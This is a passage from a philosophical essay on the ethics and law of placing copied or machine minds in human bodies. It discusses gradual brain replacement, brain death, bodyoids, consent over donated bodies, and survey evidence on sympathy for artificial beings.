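Bradley and Saad also list milder policies. Governments could forbid only the designs that combine signs of consciousness with dangerous abilities, or fund research into which systems have interests. They could also tax the use of a system according to how strongly it shows signs of being a moral patient, multiplied by how badly the treatment would wrong it if it were one. If both were scored from 0 to 1, a company using a system that scored 0.2 for signs and 0.5 for treatment would pay 10% of the full rate. This might be sensible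 for a doubtful case such as an emulated fly. But the translator would score close to 1 on the signs, and the tax would still let a company torture the translator if it could afford to pay.

Delay would give researchers time to answer some of these questions, but it also has drawbacks. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. They tentatively recommend developing it openly, with free software, if computers can be made secure, but openness may make things worse if they can't.

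An enforceable speed limit would also make the effects gradual, even if processors were fast, so governments that could enforce one would have little reason to hurry. If governments couldn't enforce a limit, they probably couldn't stop people from stealing and torturing copies either, which seems a better reason to wait than to start early.

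## Machine brains in human bodies

A copied mind on a server can't open a door or carry a tray, so someone might want to put one into a living human body, with a computer in the skull in place of the brain. Nobody knows how to do this. The computer would have to exchange signals with every nerve that enters the skull, and each optic nerve has about a million fibres. It would also have to keep the body breathing and manage many of its hormones. Most familiar examples come from fiction, and they often mix up quite different beings.

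Suppose a courier brings a parcel to the publishing company, and someone who looks entirely human signs for it. The courier may have met:

- a manufactured worker, whose living body and living brain both came from a factory
- a copied mind, such as the translator's, on a computer inside someone's former body
- a patient whose surgeons have replaced her brain, part by part, with electronics
- a programmed machine that copies nobody, installed in a human body
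- a remote-controlled body with no mind of its own, which someone steers from another building

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, first performed in 1921, introduced the word "robot", from a Czech word for forced labour. Its robots are workers made in a factory from a substance that behaves like living matter, and they have nerves and bones. The factory's managers decide to make them feel pain, because robots who feel nothing keep damaging themselves in the machinery. The replicants in the film *Blade Runner* (1982) are so similar to people that the police need a test of emotional reactions to identify them. One replicant, Rachael, has another woman's childhood memories and believes that she is human.

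Bryson seems right to describe all these workers as modified clones. None of them has a machine for a brain, so doubts about whether computers can feel don't apply to them. They are therefore poor guides to what anyone would owe a computer in a human body.

### What a living body adds to moral standing

If moral standing depends on the mind's capacities, as *When to create embryos or organoids for research* assumes, the translator would have the same standing in a body as on a server. A programmed machine would have whatever standing its own mind deserved, and a remote-controlled body would have none.

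Some people think instead that every living human organism matters, whether or not it has a mind. Oderberg (2019) argues in *Death, unity, and the brain* that a human being dies when the organism loses its unity, and that only decomposition is a sure sign of this. If he is right, a body whose brain has stopped working may still be a living human being. In that case, a company that put a machine into it would be operating on a patient rather than reusing a corpse.

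Some evidence supports the biological part of this view. *Death as the Cessation of an Organism and the Moral Status Alternative* describes Alan Shewmon's finding that some brain-dead patients stay in that state for more than a week, or even many years. Their bodies can keep working as integrated wholes, which is hard to explain if they are only collections of organs on life support.

But a body can be alive without being the person who used to live in it. Shores describes the philosopher William Hasker's view that if a brain were transplanted, the mind would go with it. Most people would probably expect to wake up wherever their brain went, and would care much less about the body left behind. Someone who agrees with Oderberg can fairly reply that where the person went doesn't settle what we may do with a living human organism. But it would then follow, oddly, that a body run by a program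 as simple as a lift's has a stronger claim to protection than the translator on her server.

A body might also be necessary for feeling anything. Human brain organoids are small pieces of human brain tissue grown in a laboratory. Some neuroscientists and philosophers dismiss worries that organoids could become conscious, partly because organoids have no body and don't interact with their surroundings. *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids* calls this dismissal premature.

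If feeling requires a body, the translator would be more likely to feel something in one than on a server. Someone who agrees with Seth, who connects consciousness with staying alive, might be partly reassured because the translator would have a real heartbeat to regulate, but her simulated neurons still wouldn't have to keep themselves alive. Helping to run a living body also can't be enough for consciousness, since a ventilator does that and nobody thinks it feels anything.

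### Replacing a brain part by part

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined moving a mind into a computer while the patient stayed awake. In Shores's account, surgeons open the patient's skull and instruments monitor the neurons in a thin surface layer of the brain. A program learns to imitate them. Once it is accurate enough, a device overrides the layer and the program takes over the layer's function. If the patient feels no change, the surgeons remove the layer permanently and start on the next. When the skull is empty, they withdraw the device and the body dies, but the mind supposedly continues in a robot.

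The patient's report that she feels no change isn't much of a safeguard. If the program sends the rest of her brain the right signals, she will say this whether or not it is true, just as a copy would say it is conscious whether or not it is. Chalmers's argument about gradual replacement also relies on such reports.

Moravec thinks that a person is a pattern and that everything else is "mere jelly". He says that by midlife our bodies have replaced every atom we were born with, and that we survive this. The claim about atoms isn't quite true, because most neurons in the cortex last a lifetime and keep much of their original DNA. Replacing a molecule in a living cell is also a much smaller change than replacing the cell with a program.

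Moravec's story, in which surgeons remove a patient's brain layer by layer and electronics take over its functions, would produce a machine brain in a human body if the electronics ended up in her skull. The patient was a person when she arrived at the hospital, and it is hard to believe that removing any single layer made her stop being one. That doesn't prove she is still a person at the end, since small steps can add up to a large change. But especially if she is asking when she can go home, the hospital would need a very good reason to treat her as anything other than a person.

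Replacing her brain with a machine clearly changes how much control other people could have over her. Makers of medical implants already have some power over their patients. In 2017 American regulators approved a security update for about 465,000 pacemakers that an intruder with the right equipment might have been able to reprogram. Around 2020 the company Second Sight stopped supporting its retinal implants, leaving more than 350 people with devices they might not be able to get repaired. The patient depends more on a manufacturer with each layer the surgeons replace, and eventually the manufacturer could change her desires.

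### Controlling a mind that has a body

The powers that make a copied mind so easy to control on a server don't all work on a body:

| Case | Can someone duplicate it? | Can someone pause it? | Can someone reset it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufactured worker | The design, but not the memories | Only with drugs | No |
| Copied mind in a body | The mind, but not the body | Yes, with life support | The mind, but not the body |
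| Patient with a partly replaced brain | Only the electronic parts | Not safely | Only the electronic parts |
| Programmed machine in a body | The program, but not the body | Yes, with life support | The program, but not the body |
| Remote-controlled body | No | Yes, with life support | No |

Pausing the translator does her no harm when she runs on a server, but if she runs in a human body, the pause could kill it, because breathing depends on signals from the brain and the heart stops soon after breathing does. The company would need a separate controller to keep the body breathing, and a nurse to look after it if the pause lasted more than a few hours.

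Resetting her would also be harder to hide. If the administrator restored a week-old copy of her mind, her body would still be a week older, and she might wake up with a bruise or a broken wrist that she couldn't remember getting. On a server, she would have no evidence of what happened in the missing week unless somebody else had kept a record.

The makers of the replicants in *Blade Runner* can't reset their workers. They worry that replicants will develop their own emotions after a few years, so they build them to die after four. Rachael's maker also gives her false memories, because he thinks replicants are easier to control if they have a past. He implants the memories before she first wakes, so he doesn't need access to her mind afterwards.

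A body would also limit how fast the translator could usefully think. At a thousand times human speed, a one-second reach for a cup would seem to take her about 17 minutes. She would probably want to run at normal speed, which a regulator would also want.

But a body would expose her to dangers that the server didn't. Hurting her would no longer require access to the server, since anyone with a knife could do it in the street. Her employer could lock her in a room or stop feeding her without knowing anything about computers. On the other hand, she could walk to a police station if the door were open.

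Controlling a body remotely harms any mind that occupies it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's story "Where Am I?" (1978) describes a man whose brain sits in a vat and controls his body by radio. A switch can transfer control to a computer duplicate of the brain. Whichever is disconnected still receives everything the body sees and hears, but can't move it, and finds this horrible. An administrator could do the same to the translator by sending his own commands to her muscles while she watched, and a courier watching her sign for a parcel would not notice anything wrong.

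### Sympathy for a human appearance

People's reactions to artificial beings depend partly on whether they look human. In *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024) showed 1,163 people in the United States descriptions of two artificial beings at a time and asked which it would be more wrong to harm. They explained that artificial beings could include virtual copies of human brains. Each participant made 13 choices between beings whose features varied at random.

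People were 15.9 percentage points more likely to choose a being if it had a human-like body than if it had no body. A robot-like body added only 6.6 points. The largest effects came from acting on moral judgments, which added 23.7 points, and expressing emotions, which added 22.1. Working for a business instead of providing companionship lowered the likelihood by 9.9 points.

If these effects simply add up, a companion with a human-like body has an advantage of about 26 points over a faceless office worker that is otherwise the same. The researchers deliberately described only behaviour and appearance, not whether either being felt anything. People could therefore feel a lot of sympathy for a remote-controlled body when its operator would deserve it more.

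The translator could express emotions and moral opinions without a face, and these mattered more than a body did. But the company decides what leaves the server. If it passes on only her finished translations, readers may never learn that she objected to anything.

These were choices about imaginary beings, so they may not predict what people would do, and the participants weren't a representative sample of Americans. Some might have thought it worse to harm a being with a body because they pictured a kick instead of a deletion. Ladak and colleagues asked 20 more people about this, and most gave reasons about the beings themselves. They also cite research finding that people can be more abusive towards human-like machines, and that machines with apparent emotions can seem creepy, so a human face may not protect the translator from everyone.

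Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, questioned 1,169 American adults. They found no significant difference in how connected to humans people considered exact digital copies of human brains and complex language algorithms, though people's moral concern for the two did differ significantly. The result about connection gives some support to Caplan's prediction that people won't see copies as human, although nobody in the survey had met a copy.

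Moving the copy into a body might not solve this. In the survey's 2021 wave, about 65% of people supported a ban on robot-human hybrids.

### Whether the body is legally dead

In many countries, someone whose brain has irreversibly stopped working is legally dead, even if machines keep the heart beating. In 2013 doctors in California declared a 13-year-old girl, Jahi McMath, dead on this basis. Her family took her to New Jersey, which makes an exception for people whose religion rejects brain death, and the state treated her as alive until 2018.

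Suppose a clinic removes the translator's brain to scan it but keeps her body on a ventilator. Most American states follow a model law from 1981, under which a person is dead if all functions of the entire brain have irreversibly ceased. Her body would meet this test. If the clinic then put a computer running her copied mind into the skull, she might be able to move, speak and ask for a lawyer after meeting the legal test for death.

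Her lawyer could argue that the loss of function wasn't irreversible, because the computer restored it. He could compare her to a patient with an artificial heart, whom nobody calls dead. The other side could answer that the law's test for the heart concerns circulation, which a pump can provide, while its test for the brain concerns the organ itself. They could say that her brain's functions ended when the clinic sliced it up, and that a different device now does something similar. A court could reasonably accept either argument. If it decided that she had never died, her heirs would have to give back her house.

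The argument about restored function is much weaker if the computer runs somebody else's mind. The original woman would still be dead, and another person would be using her body. If the computer runs an ordinary program, it seems best to say that the body is legally dead and a machine is operating it, even if it can walk well. A patient whose surgeons replaced her brain gradually would have the best case for still being alive, because her brain functions never stopped.

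A machine might also claim to be a legal person because it does what a brain does. *The legal personhood of human brain organoids* describes a similar argument by Andrea Lavazza and Federico Gustavo Pizzetti. They reason that if a person's life ends when brain activity ends, then laboratory-grown brain tissue with the relevant activity should count as a living person. The paper says this argument is open to criticism. One problem is that a test for death is meant for someone who was already a person, so it doesn't establish what makes something else a person.

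For now, lab-grown human brain tissue counts as property. *Human Brain Organoid Research and Applications* says this will probably continue for some time, but raises the possibility of legal personhood for systems that combine human neural tissue with silicon. Researchers have already connected human neurons to chips and had them play simple video games. A future machine brain could contain living human cells, which would make it difficult to apply a law that simply separated humans from machines.

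### Bodies grown without brains

A body that had never had a brain would have no former occupant to object. In *Ethically Sourced “Spare” Human Bodies Could Revolutionize Medicine*, Charlesworth, Greely and Nakauchi (2025) discuss using stem cells to make "bodyoids", bodies that couldn't be conscious. Animal bodyoids could provide meat or be used in research without causing pain, while human ones could supply organs for transplants. They propose bodyoids mainly for medicine, not to house machines, and consider the ethical concerns substantial, especially for human bodyoids.

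Nobody can make a human bodyoid yet. The Free Press' *Scientists Want to Make Real-Life Zombies* (2025), a critical reply, says the proposal relies on advances in stem cells, gene editing and artificial wombs.

In 2026 the startup R3 Bio announced similar plans for brainless "organ sacks", first to replace laboratory animals and eventually to supply human organs. According to NDTV's *Silicon Valley Startup Wants To Grow 'Headless Humans' To Replace Animal Testing*, the company says it has developed the technology for mice but hasn't used it. Its website describes a more modest near-term aim of testing products on cell cultures.

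NDTV also quotes two scientists who object. Jose Cibelli of Michigan State University asks what safety would mean when someone is trying to create an abnormal human. George Church of Harvard finds a whole brainless body repulsive and not very useful, since nearly all transplant patients need only one organ. His point about usefulness wouldn't apply to a machine that was going to walk around, because it would need the whole body, but putting a machine in the body might make the repulsion worse. In Wired's *A Billionaire-Backed Startup Wants to Grow ‘Organ Sacks’ to Replace Animal Testing* (2026), the bioethicist Henry Greely, who helped to write the bodyoid proposal, says the "yuck factor" would depend partly on how the results look and behave. A body with a machine in its head would look and behave like a person.

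The law might not treat a bodyoid as a thing, either. The American federal definition of a person requires live birth. It counts a beating heart as enough to be alive and doesn't mention a working brain. A bodyoid born to a woman could therefore be a person under one law and dead under another. One from an artificial womb might be neither, because the definition requires the child to have left its mother.

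Florida's Supreme Court has ruled on a somewhat similar case. In 1992 a baby called Theresa Pearson was born in Florida without most of her brain, and her parents wanted to donate her organs. Her brainstem still worked, so she wasn't dead under the usual test. She died within days of her birth. The court refused to make an exception that would have counted her as legally dead, although she had no prospect of ever being conscious. A bodyoid with a working brainstem might get the same protection, whereas one with no brain would need a machine to breathe.

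### Who has a claim to the body

Suppose a woman signed an organ donor card before she died, and a company wants to put a machine brain in her body and have it do housework. Her signature doesn't cover this, because American law generally allows people to donate their bodies only for transplants, treatment, research or education. Even for a transplant, taking her face or a hand would require separate permission. Letting a machine use her whole body, including her face and fingerprints, should require at least that.

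If she left no instructions, her family would usually have a say, but in most places relatives don't own the body and have only a limited right to possess it for burial. It seems reasonable to let them refuse the company's request, but to let them agree only if she had said she would want it. Otherwise, her children might come across her body in a supermarket and find that it didn't recognize them.

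Someone who shares Oderberg's view would say that nobody can give this permission, because the body is still a living human being. One response is to accept that brain-dead bodies may be biologically alive and treat their death as a legal fiction, something the law treats as true for a particular purpose. *The intractable problems with brain death and possible solutions* discusses two difficulties with this proposal: the public would have to know that it was a fiction, and the same reasoning would extend to people who have permanently lost consciousness but aren't brain-dead.

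The second difficulty would be much more serious if companies could profit from acquiring bodies. A fiction that lets doctors save a patient with a failing liver would also need a new justification if a company used it to acquire a body to work as a waiter, because the purpose would be different.

A bodyoid has no family in the usual sense, but it grows from someone's cells. If a laboratory grew one from the translator's skin, the bodyoid would have her face, so the laboratory should ask her first. An identical twin doesn't need her permission to have the same face, because a twin is a person with a claim to her own body, and the laboratory has no comparable claim.

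Once a copied mind lives in a body with proper consent, the body should be hers. Relatives can't take back a donated kidney just because they dislike the recipient, and neither the company nor the donor's children should be able to evict her. If the company never had consent, she and the donor's family may both be its victims. A patient with a stolen kidney might die without it, but the translator could move to a server if someone secured a place for her first, and the family could then bury the body. If she had nowhere else to go, removing her would kill a person, so the family should have to wait to hold the funeral.
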